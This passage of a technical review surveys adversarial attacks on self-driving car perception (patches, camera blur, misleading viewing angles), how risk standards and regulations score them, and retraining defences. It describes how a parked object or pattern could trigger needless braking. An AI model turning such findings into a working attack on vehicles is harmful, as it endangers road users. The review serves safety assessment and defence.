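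A rule in the driving software can keep a recognition error from steering a car out of its lane. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs by placing adversarial patches in CARLA, a driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, so the car's movements determined what its camera recorded next. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it changed the direction output by two of the models, but neither car left its lane. When the output direction differed too much from the GPS route, a rule replaced it. With the rule switched off, one car left its lane and the other still didn't, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the error.

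A test can also add such protection by accident. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, can override a model's steering and steer towards the next point on the route instead. A model fooled by an attack could then appear to steer safely.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route. The simulated attack blurred the camera image with sound waves and left all other sensors alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. With blur in every frame, the score fell from 100 to 0.13 for Transfuser and from 74 to 1.5 for Interfuser. Both programs also use lidar, so a working second sensor does not guarantee safe driving if the program relies heavily on the camera.

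Even blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which matches the penalty for two collisions with vehicles. Interfuser scored 70 with the same blur. Sahu and colleagues attribute its greater resistance to a safety controller that limits the model's actions. The controller also made Interfuser drive so slowly that it ran out of time even without an attack. The scores are noisy, though. Interfuser scored 100 under some settings of another attack, higher than with no attack.

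The planners in *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) have no final safety check. They score thousands of possible paths, or in one case a small set, and output the one with the highest score. A small change to the image can give an unsafe path the highest score. When the attacker had full knowledge of the models, changing the pixels of one camera's image produced collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7%. Simulated printed patches were much weaker against some of the planners. *Off the Rails* evaluated the planned paths on recorded drives, so the planners could not correct a bad path a moment later.

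Recorded drives can be a poor guide to closed-loop safety. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two planners in closed-loop scenes designed to be dangerous. With no attack on the images, SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of tests and DiffusionDrive, one of Bouzidi and colleagues' targets, in 37.5%. Extra training cut SparseDrive's rate to 12.2% but did not change its collision rate on ordinary recorded drives.

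Models that reason in words have similar weaknesses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and a billboard. Three driving models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without the patch. The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds at two frames per second, which is long enough to matter at the 30 km/h of the pedestrian test. The researchers did not measure how often these recommendations would cause a crash.

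An attack's effect on crashes can be much smaller. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), which corrupted the text given to driving models, successful attacks added only three or four collisions and sometimes replaced one failure with another.

### Missed objects and needless braking

Missed objects and false detections cause different kinds of harm, so *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring them separately. It calculates how much speed the car loses by braking unnecessarily for a false detection, and how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision with a missed object.

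In these studies, attacks caused needless braking or stopping more often than crashes. Ju and colleagues' moving illusion caused hard braking in simulation, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues' stereo attack triggered emergency braking in a real vehicle. Wong and colleagues stopped all three programs they tested, and the patch in the 2021 study mostly left the planner without a path. Missed objects led to collisions or crossed stop lines only in simulation.

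*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes closed-loop simulations of an attack that falsifies the data cars share with each other. The victim car braked on a clear road when the false data shifted another vehicle into its lane. Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the lane in the data delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

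Causing a crash with a false object is probably easier than doing so by hiding a real one, because a brief error can be enough to trigger the brakes, whereas a real object has to stay missed for a second or more. Missing an object is usually more dangerous, but needless braking can also cause a crash. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, and the driver behind follows one second back and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if the second car brakes equally hard, it hits the first at about 33 km/h. With a two-second gap, it stops in time.

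Some tests may also overlook this harm. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still; the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A car stopped by an attack could therefore score well for comfort.

### Did any of these tests vary the viewpoint?

Ju and colleagues come closest to testing a viewpoint attack all the way to braking, because their pattern depends on a changing angle. Most of the other studies varied the viewpoint only incidentally. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed signs from the driving lane, so the angle changed with the distance. Bouzidi and colleagues rotated and distorted their patches, and Fernandez and colleagues shifted theirs by up to five pixels, to make the attacks more reliable. Sahu and colleagues did not vary the viewpoint at all.

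*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test library with a wide range of faults, mentions viewing angle as a reason why objects can be hard to recognise. But none of its six object-level faults covers viewing angle. They are motion blur and five kinds of damage to lidar data.

Hashimoto and colleagues cite a closed-loop CARLA study by Stelzer and colleagues, with no attacker, in which driving got worse when the sensor arrangement differed from the one used in training. Training with several arrangements helped. Moving a car's camera could therefore plausibly affect its driving, but the study doesn't show how often a deliberate shift would cause a crash. None of these studies measured whether a car would even brake for an unaltered vehicle parked at a chosen angle.

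## How the risk is scored, and which rules require it

Car manufacturers have to decide how much effort to put into addressing a weakness before anyone exploits it. The industry mainly uses two rating methods for this. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the safety standard ISO 26262, covers malfunctions that happen without an attacker. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. Viewpoint attacks don't fit neatly into either method, because the weakness an attacker exploits may also cause accidents when there is no attacker.

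### HARA: severity, exposure and controllability

HARA starts with something the car might wrongly do, such as braking hard for no reason, and a driving situation in which this would be dangerous. Assessors then give three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in that driving situation. E4 means more than a tenth of driving time, and E1 means that most drivers meet the situation less than once a year.
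- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or other people at risk can avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strictly engineers must design and test the function. If none of the ratings is zero, assessors can find the level by adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM ("quality management"), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality controls are enough.

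Assessors assume that the car brakes for no reason and rate how bad that would be, without rating how likely the malfunction is.

### TARA: impact and feasibility

TARA replaces exposure with the difficulty of the attack. Assessors first rate the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. For safety, they can carry over the HARA severity, so S2 becomes "major" and S3 becomes "severe".

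They then rate the attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example method that adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack:

| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A day or less: 0 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
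| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-made items: 9 |

An attack that scores up to 13 points is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then decides whether to reduce, avoid, share (through insurance, for example) or accept the risk.

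Feasibility measures how easily someone could carry out an attack, not how likely anyone is to try. None of the five factors covers whether the attacker could get the same result more simply, for example with traffic cones. An attack can therefore score highly even if every plausible attacker would choose the simpler method.

### One workflow for both

HARA and TARA usually produce separate documents. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two methods in a single workflow for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. Both analyses start from the same description of the system, a neural network that receives camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the image, to the planner. HARA then identifies malfunctions and dangerous situations, while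 TARA lists what needs protecting (the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs) and how someone might attack it. After the ratings, HARA produces safety goals and TARA produces decisions on how to treat each risk.

The team applied the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks, two of which matter for viewpoint attacks. The first is poor generalisation. The safety hazard is that the car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions, and the matching threat is that an attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car. The second is poor robustness, meaning sensitivity to altered inputs. One of its threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. The team rated both threats as high impact, medium feasibility and high overall risk.

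An unaltered truck parked at a misleading angle would fit best under generalisation, and a vehicle with a special pattern under robustness. For viewpoint attacks, the workflow's main benefit is that it shows the accident and the attack side by side, so a manufacturer can see that one fix might deal with both. It doesn't make the ratings more accurate. Pavlitska and colleagues describe them as subjective and based on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

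### A patterned van, scored both ways

Suppose a parked van carries the pattern from Ju and colleagues' moving illusion, and a passing car brakes hard because its software classifies the van as pulling out. The ratings below are illustrative.

The danger comes mostly from the car behind. In the earlier example of emergency braking from 50 km/h with another car one second behind, the rear car hits the front one at about 33 km/h. Even if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, it hits at about 25 km/h. Serious injuries are possible and the rear driver can do little to avoid the crash, which suggests severity S2 and controllability C3. Driving in town with another car close behind is common, so exposure is E4. The total is 9, or ASIL C.

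A second assessor might use gentler braking of 3 m/s², the threshold that Ju and colleagues counted as a success. The second car would then hit the first with a speed difference of about 16 km/h if it braked no harder, but would avoid it by braking at 8 m/s². S1 and C2 would be reasonable ratings, and the result is ASIL A. A third assessor might keep the emergency braking but describe the situation as "driving past a van with a pattern that changes with the angle". Hardly anyone does this, so exposure falls to E1 and the result is QM.

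| Assessor | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: emergency braking, car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |
| Second: gentler braking, car close behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
| Third: emergency braking, "patterned van" | S2 | E1 | C3 | QM |

In the TARA, an impact of S2 counts as "major". Feasibility depends almost entirely on whether the attacker can get the car's detector. If the manufacturer uses a public model with few changes, an expert might need less than a month. The attack then scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for public knowledge, 1 for an easy window of opportunity and 4 for specialised equipment. The total is 15, so feasibility is medium.

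If the detector is secret, the attacker has to steal or reconstruct it, because Ju and colleagues' patterns hardly transferred between detectors. That might take up to six months (17 points) and require strictly confidential knowledge (11 points). These two factors alone total 28 points, so the attack's feasibility is rated very low whatever the attacker's skill or equipment.

To turn these ratings into a risk value, a formula from Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, is convenient. It numbers impact I and feasibility F from 1 to 4:

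risk = max(1, round(5 · I · F / 16))

The printed formula rounds before multiplying by five, so it could only give 1 or 5. The published scores include 2, 3 and 4, so the rounding must have come after the multiplication, as it does here. A major impact (3) with medium feasibility (3) gives a risk of 3. The same impact with very low feasibility (1) gives a risk of 1.

So the same van can get anything from QM to ASIL C, and a risk value of 1 or 3, without any assessor making an obvious mistake. Tests could settle most of these disagreements. A closed-track test would show how hard the car brakes, and a transfer test would show whether a substitute detector is good enough. But more data would not settle the disagreement over the third assessor's choice of situation.

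### Does HARA underrate rare situations?

Exposure measures how often a situation occurs in ordinary driving, but an attacker can deliberately create a situation that rarely occurs. HARA might therefore give a low rating to the weaknesses that are most useful to an attacker.

For the patterned van, this argument is mostly wrong. Exposure should describe the circumstances that make sudden braking dangerous, and the pattern is only one possible cause of the braking. A car close behind is just as common whether the cause is a pattern, a shadow or a software bug. The third assessor also divided driving situations so finely that the ASIL dropped inappropriately, which ISO 26262 tells assessors not to do. Once that is corrected, exposure is already at its maximum, so the attacker cannot raise it.

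The argument is much stronger for a missed obstacle. Suppose a detector fails to recognise a truck lying on its side across the lane. Here the rare object is part of the dangerous situation, since without the truck there is nothing to hit. Most drivers never meet an overturned truck, so exposure is E1. With S3 and C3, the total is 7, which gives ASIL A. If overturned trucks were common, the same failure would get ASIL D. The rating doesn't account for an attacker who can put a truck in that position and so make it common at one place and time.

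HARA was never meant for attacks, and TARA has no exposure rating, but the same error can return through TARA's feasibility rating. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of the attack with an unfamiliar object as only medium, giving "rare input" as the reason in their table. How rarely an object appears in traffic is a poor guide to how hard it is to find or build. A van parked at 40 degrees to the kerb may be as rare as a truck on its side, but the truck is difficult to arrange and the van takes a minute. The feasibility rating should depend on the effort needed to find the angle and park the van that way.

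Giving every possible attack the maximum exposure rating would also be a mistake. Suppose a company runs 5,000 cars, each car passes 100,000 parked vehicles a year, and the software brakes wrongly for one parked vehicle in a million because of its angle. That makes 500 false alarms a year by chance. Someone who knows a failing angle could park a van at that angle for a day, beside a road that 500 of the company's cars use, and cause another 500. But if the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected number of false alarms from attacks is only 5 a year, a hundredth of the number that happen by chance.

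The exposure problem therefore applies to some missed objects, and it matters most to those planning for a worst case, such as a city that fears coordinated disruption. Average harm over a year depends most on how often people attempt such attacks. Neither HARA nor TARA estimates that frequency, and there is very little data to estimate it from because no attack on a car has been confirmed.

### Why published scores disagree

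Several research teams have scored attacks on self-driving cars using methods that need less information than a full HARA or TARA. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), the UC ITS report, surveys 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorts the attacks into eight types. It defines risk as the likelihood that someone will use an attack in real life.

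They name seven metrics that should affect this likelihood. Four are the attacker's knowledge, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to weather and lighting, and the level at which researchers tested it (one component, a simulation or a whole car). The other three are deployability, stealthiness and cost, and only these three count towards the scores so far. Each is worth 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher values for whatever suits the attacker, and the score is the product of the three:

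| Attack type | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a vehicle | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

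The scores are useful for ranking but are not probabilities, so a score of 1 does not mean that someone is certain to use a printed image. Chakraborty and Chen call the values subjective and say that proper ones would require a user study.

None of the eight attack types covers an unaltered object at a misleading angle, even though the assessment's stated scope includes changes to an object's position. Under the same scoring rules, a van parked at a misleading angle would get the maximum score of 1 because it is easy to deploy, inconspicuous and cheap. That is far too high for an attack that nobody has shown to work on a car. If effectiveness and required knowledge were each included as a factor of 1/3, the score would fall to 0.11, between the 3D object and electromagnetic interference. The four missing metrics matter more for viewpoint attacks than for most others, because finding an angle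 that works is harder than placing the object.

Kühr and colleagues used the ISO/SAE 21434 approach instead, in a review of 42 papers on camera security. They rated impact by the effect on safety, the effect on the car's operation, and whether the attacker can control the result. For feasibility they used four of the standard's five factors, leaving out the time needed. They measured the window of opportunity by how far away the attack works. Where the two studies cover similar attacks, their scores often point in opposite directions:

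| Attack | Chakraborty and Chen (0.04 to 1) | Kühr and colleagues (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed images | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 3D objects | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 3 |
| Projected light | 0.04 | 3 to 5 |
| Sound | 0.04 | 1 |

Chakraborty and Chen rank printed images at the top and projectors at the bottom, while Kühr and colleagues rank projectors at the top and printed images in the lower half. The rankings differ because the studies count different things. Many attacks with printed patterns need full knowledge of the target model, which lowers their score only in Kühr and colleagues' ranking. Projectors are conspicuous and expensive, which lowers their score only in Chakraborty and Chen's. Each study leaves out something a real attacker would care about.

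In the camera review, the two attacks closest to viewpoint attacks received very different scores. The turtle and baseball by Athalye and colleagues, which fool a model from many angles, received a risk score of 1, partly because the attack needs full knowledge of the model and has a working distance under one metre. This rating reflects the experiment more than the method, because the researchers photographed small objects at close range and a full-size vehicle would be visible from much further away.

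The other attack exploits moiré, the false stripes that appear when a fine regular pattern overlaps a camera's pixel grid. It got a 4 because it needs no knowledge of the model, uses standard equipment and works from up to 10 m away. The review sorts attacks into eight classes, including printed or physical objects, targeted light, and timing attacks. An unaltered object at a chosen angle doesn't fit well into any of them.

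*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach. It scores 42 threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness). "Adversarial visual input" scored 3.8, tied with five others for the highest score. "Camera image tampering" scored 3.4 and "tampering with the environment" scored 2.8.

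A viewpoint attack could reasonably be classed as adversarial visual input or as tampering with the environment, which covers physical tricks that make sensors misread their surroundings. The scores for these two categories differ by a full point, mainly because adversarial visual input is rated 4 for both exploitability and affected users, while tampering with the environment is rated 1 for both. The assessor's choice of category would therefore largely determine the score.

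Physically destroying the sensors also scored 2.8, though Wong Paz and colleagues expect it to be very rare because it is loud and obvious. DREAD does not rate how conspicuous an attack is, so they mention this only in their comments and it does not affect the score. They also miscalculated some averages. For example, their ratings for a buffer overflow attack on the car's modem average 3.2, but they list the score as 2.6.

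Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed over 170 papers and introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity. Their "exposure" concerns attacks, whereas HARA's measures how often a driving situation occurs. They mainly conclude that researchers need to evaluate attacks more realistically, and they call for more work on whole systems and on transfer between models. Assessors of viewpoint attacks also have to guess most about these two topics.

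Part of the difficulty comes from putting each threat in its own row of a table. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk Assessment Graphs* that large tables hide the connections between risks, and propose drawing them as a graph. Each point is a step in an attack, and lines lead from one step to the next and finally to the consequences. A single step can lead to several attacks. Stealing a detector, for instance, would help someone hide a truck, fake a cut-in or design a camouflage pattern. A table would probably list the theft three times, as three unlikely events, and an assessor could easily miss that one break-in makes all three attacks feasible. The graph can also include countermeasures, so an assessor could see the benefit of protecting the detector in one place, but it would not help them decide how likely the theft is.

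### Rules for car manufacturers

Many countries legally require a risk assessment before a car can be sold. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules. To have a new vehicle type approved under it, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks found and test the protection. The authority must refuse approval if the assessment is missing or leaves out any of the threats in the regulation's annex. The United States is not part of the 1958 agreement behind UNECE's vehicle rules.

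The annex lists dozens of threats, mostly to software, networks and servers. Two entries concern sensors. The first covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The second covers physical manipulation of a vehicle's hardware, including "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor". The annex's example is a magnet held near a sensor in the gearbox. Altering a car's camera would fit the second entry fairly well, but no entry describes an object or scene arranged to fool a camera.

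Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the missing entry does not automatically excuse them. But they could argue that viewpoint attacks are not relevant, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a van parked at an odd angle is not obviously a cyber threat.

The ratings also affect which protective measures the authority tests. It tests only a sample, and the regulation requires it to focus on risks that the assessment rated high. If a manufacturer gives viewpoint attacks a low rating, an outside tester is therefore less likely to check that rating. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report the results at least once a year, so it can still correct a rating that was too low.

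Only the vehicle's manufacturer can get this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. The manufacturer must pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk. This matters for cameras because a manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier may not know which views the detector gets wrong unless the contract requires the supplier to test for them.

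The regulation does not require manufacturers to use a particular rating method. UNECE mentions ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as examples of what the authority's staff should know about. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly mention neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. It covers robustness and generalisation, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. Like any publicly available specification (PAS), it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, but a court or approval authority could still treat it as evidence of good practice.

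### The EU's own assessment

European governments have also assessed the risk, in the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group consists of EU member states, which worked with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency on the report. National experts identified 107 risks and rated each for impact and likelihood. Fourteen received the highest combined rating given, "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. One of these is an attacker changing how an automated driving system works "through adversarial techniques".

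The evidence for this risk comes from research demonstrations, including patterned stickers on road signs, false images on a digital billboard and fake lidar signals aimed at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. According to the report, nobody has recorded an attack directly targeting a car's onboard AI, and such an attack would be hard to prove. The "medium likelihood" rating is therefore expert opinion about a type of event with no known cases. The category is also broad. Most of the experts' concern could be about stickers or lidar, so a manufacturer can learn little about viewpoint attacks from the rating.

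The NIS Cooperation Group believes that the existing approval rules deal with this risk if manufacturers apply them properly. It bases this partly on a generous reading of Regulation 155, whose annex, it says, explicitly includes manipulated and spoofed sensor inputs. The annex's magnet example supports including manipulation of the sensor itself, but extending it to a misleading scene in front of a working camera is a considerable stretch. The group's non-binding recommendations ask manufacturers to take the identified risks into account. Those to the Commission and member states, also non-binding, cover high-risk suppliers, information sharing and charging infrastructure, among other things, but none is specifically about attacks on a car's perception.

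### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err. That wording could cover viewpoint attacks, such as an unaltered truck in a carefully chosen pose, because it does not require anyone to change the object. However, the requirements do not apply directly to cars.

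Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text after the EU amended it in July 2026. Only a few articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes road vehicles. The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to these products directly, but the EU must take them into account when it writes approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it does so, a car manufacturer's duty to assess attacks comes mainly from Regulation 155 and the existing approval rules.

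The NIS Cooperation Group's report gives August 2027 for the rules on AI and vehicle approval, but it predates the amendment. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), published by ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, lists 2 August 2028 as the start of the obligations for AI in products and names vehicle safety components as an example. Given the limits for Section B, that date alone does not oblige a manufacturer to test a car's detector from unusual angles.

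Robots fall under different product rules. According to ERTICO, the amendment brings the AI Act's health and safety requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation step by step. Such rules would naturally apply to a factory arm that might hit someone after a camera has moved. How much viewpoint testing they will require depends on technical standards that are still to come.

How far the Act applies to surveillance cameras depends on what their software does with the images. The Act treats remote biometric identification systems as high-risk, and the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Osborne Clarke text defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A camera that matches faces in a station against a watchlist fits this definition, so its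 provider would have to consider people who avoid recognition by turning their heads.

Many systems that people try to evade fall outside the definition. A pedestrian detector like those tested by Shams and colleagues detects that someone is there but doesn't identify them. A number-plate reader identifies a car from its plate, which is not biometric data. Such systems could still count as high-risk for other reasons, such as how the police use them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are still a draft. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and it places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as running a camera at their own front door.

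Even where the Act applies in full, it doesn't specify how to score a viewpoint attack. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so assessors must still decide how to estimate the probability of a rare situation that an attacker can create. It also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose. Someone who walks past a camera side-on is not using the system, so a provider that assessed only misuse by its customers could overlook the person most likely to exploit the angle.

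## Training models to cope with unfamiliar views

If models misread views that are rare in their training images, they can be trained on more such views. Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018 that this fixed the errors for the objects they trained on but barely helped with other objects of the same type. Later methods generalize better to new objects.

How much protection this training appears to give depends partly on how researchers test it. A test on random or preset views estimates how often the model will fail by accident. But an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, would search again for views that still make the retrained model fail, and use those.

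### Searching for bad views during training

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues developed viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which makes the search for bad views part of the training. It solves this problem:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of ( E over v in pᵢ of [ L(f(Rᵢ(v)), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) )

W is the set of weights of the classifier f, and i numbers the training objects. For a single object, ViewFool maximises the expression in the outer brackets, which is the average loss over a distribution of poses plus a bonus for spreading them out. The inner "max" finds views that the classifier handles badly, as an attacker would, and the outer "min" adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets those views right.

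The team built 1,000 synthetic 3D objects from 100 classes, held back a tenth of them for testing, and made a fast type of NeRF of each. The training then goes as follows:

1. For each training object, the computer runs 50 rounds of search for poses that mislead the classifier. It describes them with a mixture of 15 bell curves.
2. It draws poses from these distributions, renders the pictures and mixes them with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
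3. It adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the errors on both kinds of picture.
4. The improved classifier now gets many of the old bad views right, so the computer searches for ten more rounds and returns to step 2. It makes 60 passes in all.

ViewFool took 8 hours per object on the team's hardware, while the new search takes about 3 minutes. Searching all 900 objects would still take 45 hours, so after the first pass the computer updates only a random selection of objects from each class.

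Objects in the same class also share their distributions. Half the time, the computer takes an object's poses from another object's distribution. This works because similar objects, such as different sofas, mislead the classifier from similar angles. Sharing lets one updated distribution serve several objects, but its main purpose is to add variety, because the distributions tended to narrow late in training and left the classifier prepared for only a few bad views.

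The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs and on views that the new search had found.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With common views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

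VIAT had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Training on random views alone produced nearly half of the improvement on bad views for ResNet-50 and about 70% of it for ViT-B/16. Searching for bad views added another 26 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16. Using a mixture of bell curves in that search mattered much less, since ResNet-50 still reached 58.8% accuracy on bad views when VIAT used ViewFool's single curve.

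It is unclear from the main text whether the team ran a new search on each retrained classifier or reused views that had fooled the original. If it reused them, an attacker who searched against the retrained classifier would succeed more often than the table suggests. Even if every search was new, the retrained ViT-B/16 still misclassified about one in six adversarial views, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one to work.

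The improvement was much smaller on real objects. In videos of objects from five classes, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average, from less than half a point for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. The videos probably contain fewer extreme views, so there was less to improve. On the ImageNet-V classes that overlapped with the training classes, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, while training on random views raised it to 32.8%.

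### A guarantee for small camera movements

Because a search can miss failing views, Ruan and colleagues also calculated a guarantee, using a technique called randomised smoothing. The computer renders the object from 1,000 poses scattered around a starting pose, classifies every picture and takes the most common label. If that label's probability is at least p, it cannot change as long as the starting pose moves by less than

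radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the spread of the poses, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The team used σ = 0.1, on a scale where each pose number can range from about −1 to 1. The radius is 0.13 if p is 0.9 and 0.23 if p is 0.99.

VIAT increased the average radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. This means the camera can turn about 27 degrees instead of 19 without changing the label, if only the yaw changes. The guarantee also holds against an adaptive attacker, apart from a 1 in 1,000 chance that the random sample was misleading.

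The calculation would be hard to use on the road, though. It started from a common view of each object, so it is of little use for a truck already on its side. It also applies to the combined answer from many rendered poses, but a car approaching an unfamiliar truck has no 3D model of it to render.

### Matching a model's outputs across views

Retraining ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects with VIAT took around 400 GPU hours. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced Omniview-Tuning, a method for CLIP-type models that needs less computation. These models convert pictures and labels into lists of numbers and compare them. If an object's list changes too much with the viewing angle, the model chooses the wrong label.

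The team collected 4.6 million pictures of nearly 95,000 objects, some rendered and some from real videos. Another AI model wrote the captions, but it also misidentified objects seen from odd angles, so the team had to tell it what each object was.

During training, the computer finds the centre of the lists for all the views of an object and picks the five views farthest from it. Leaving out a small margin, it then reduces

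caption mismatch + λ · (total distance of the five farthest views from the centre)

The caption term stops the model from making all lists alike. Identical lists would make the views of an object match perfectly, but the model would be unable to tell objects apart. For the smallest OpenCLIP model, the training changes 6.6 million of 151 million weights, which reduces computation and helps to preserve what the model has already learned. One training cycle takes about 12 GPU hours. If a cycle is one pass through all the training pictures, the whole run takes about three cycles, or 36 GPU hours.

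The main test was ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 pictures of the 1,000 synthetic objects built for VIAT. The pictures show the objects from viewpoints that the 2023 search found when attacking a ViT-B/16 classifier. Omniview-Tuning raised the smallest OpenCLIP model's accuracy on this set from 37.1% to 59.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 66.5% to 67.8%.

Both results look better than they are because the training pictures included the same 1,000 synthetic objects and ImageNet's own training photographs. On three other viewpoint benchmarks, the model gained only 2.4 to 7.5 points. Its accuracy also fell on some ordinary tasks, from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, from 53.6% to 45.8% on sketches, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on artworks and other renditions. The largest OpenCLIP model lost only 1.3 to 4.5 points on these three sets and still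 gained 16.6 points on ImageNet-V+.

Choosing the farthest views worked only slightly better than choosing views at random. Across four viewpoint benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 42.8% before training, 52.6% after training with the farthest views, and 51.5% to 51.9% after training with random ones. The farthest views may not be very bad ones, because the computer chooses them from existing pictures, whereas VIAT looks for new ones.

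The team also used a retrained CLIP model as the visual part of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. This raised the share of descriptions that named the right category from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on real photographs of objects in unusual poses. Two versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes scored 8.7% and 12.7% on ImageNet-V+, so a defence against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

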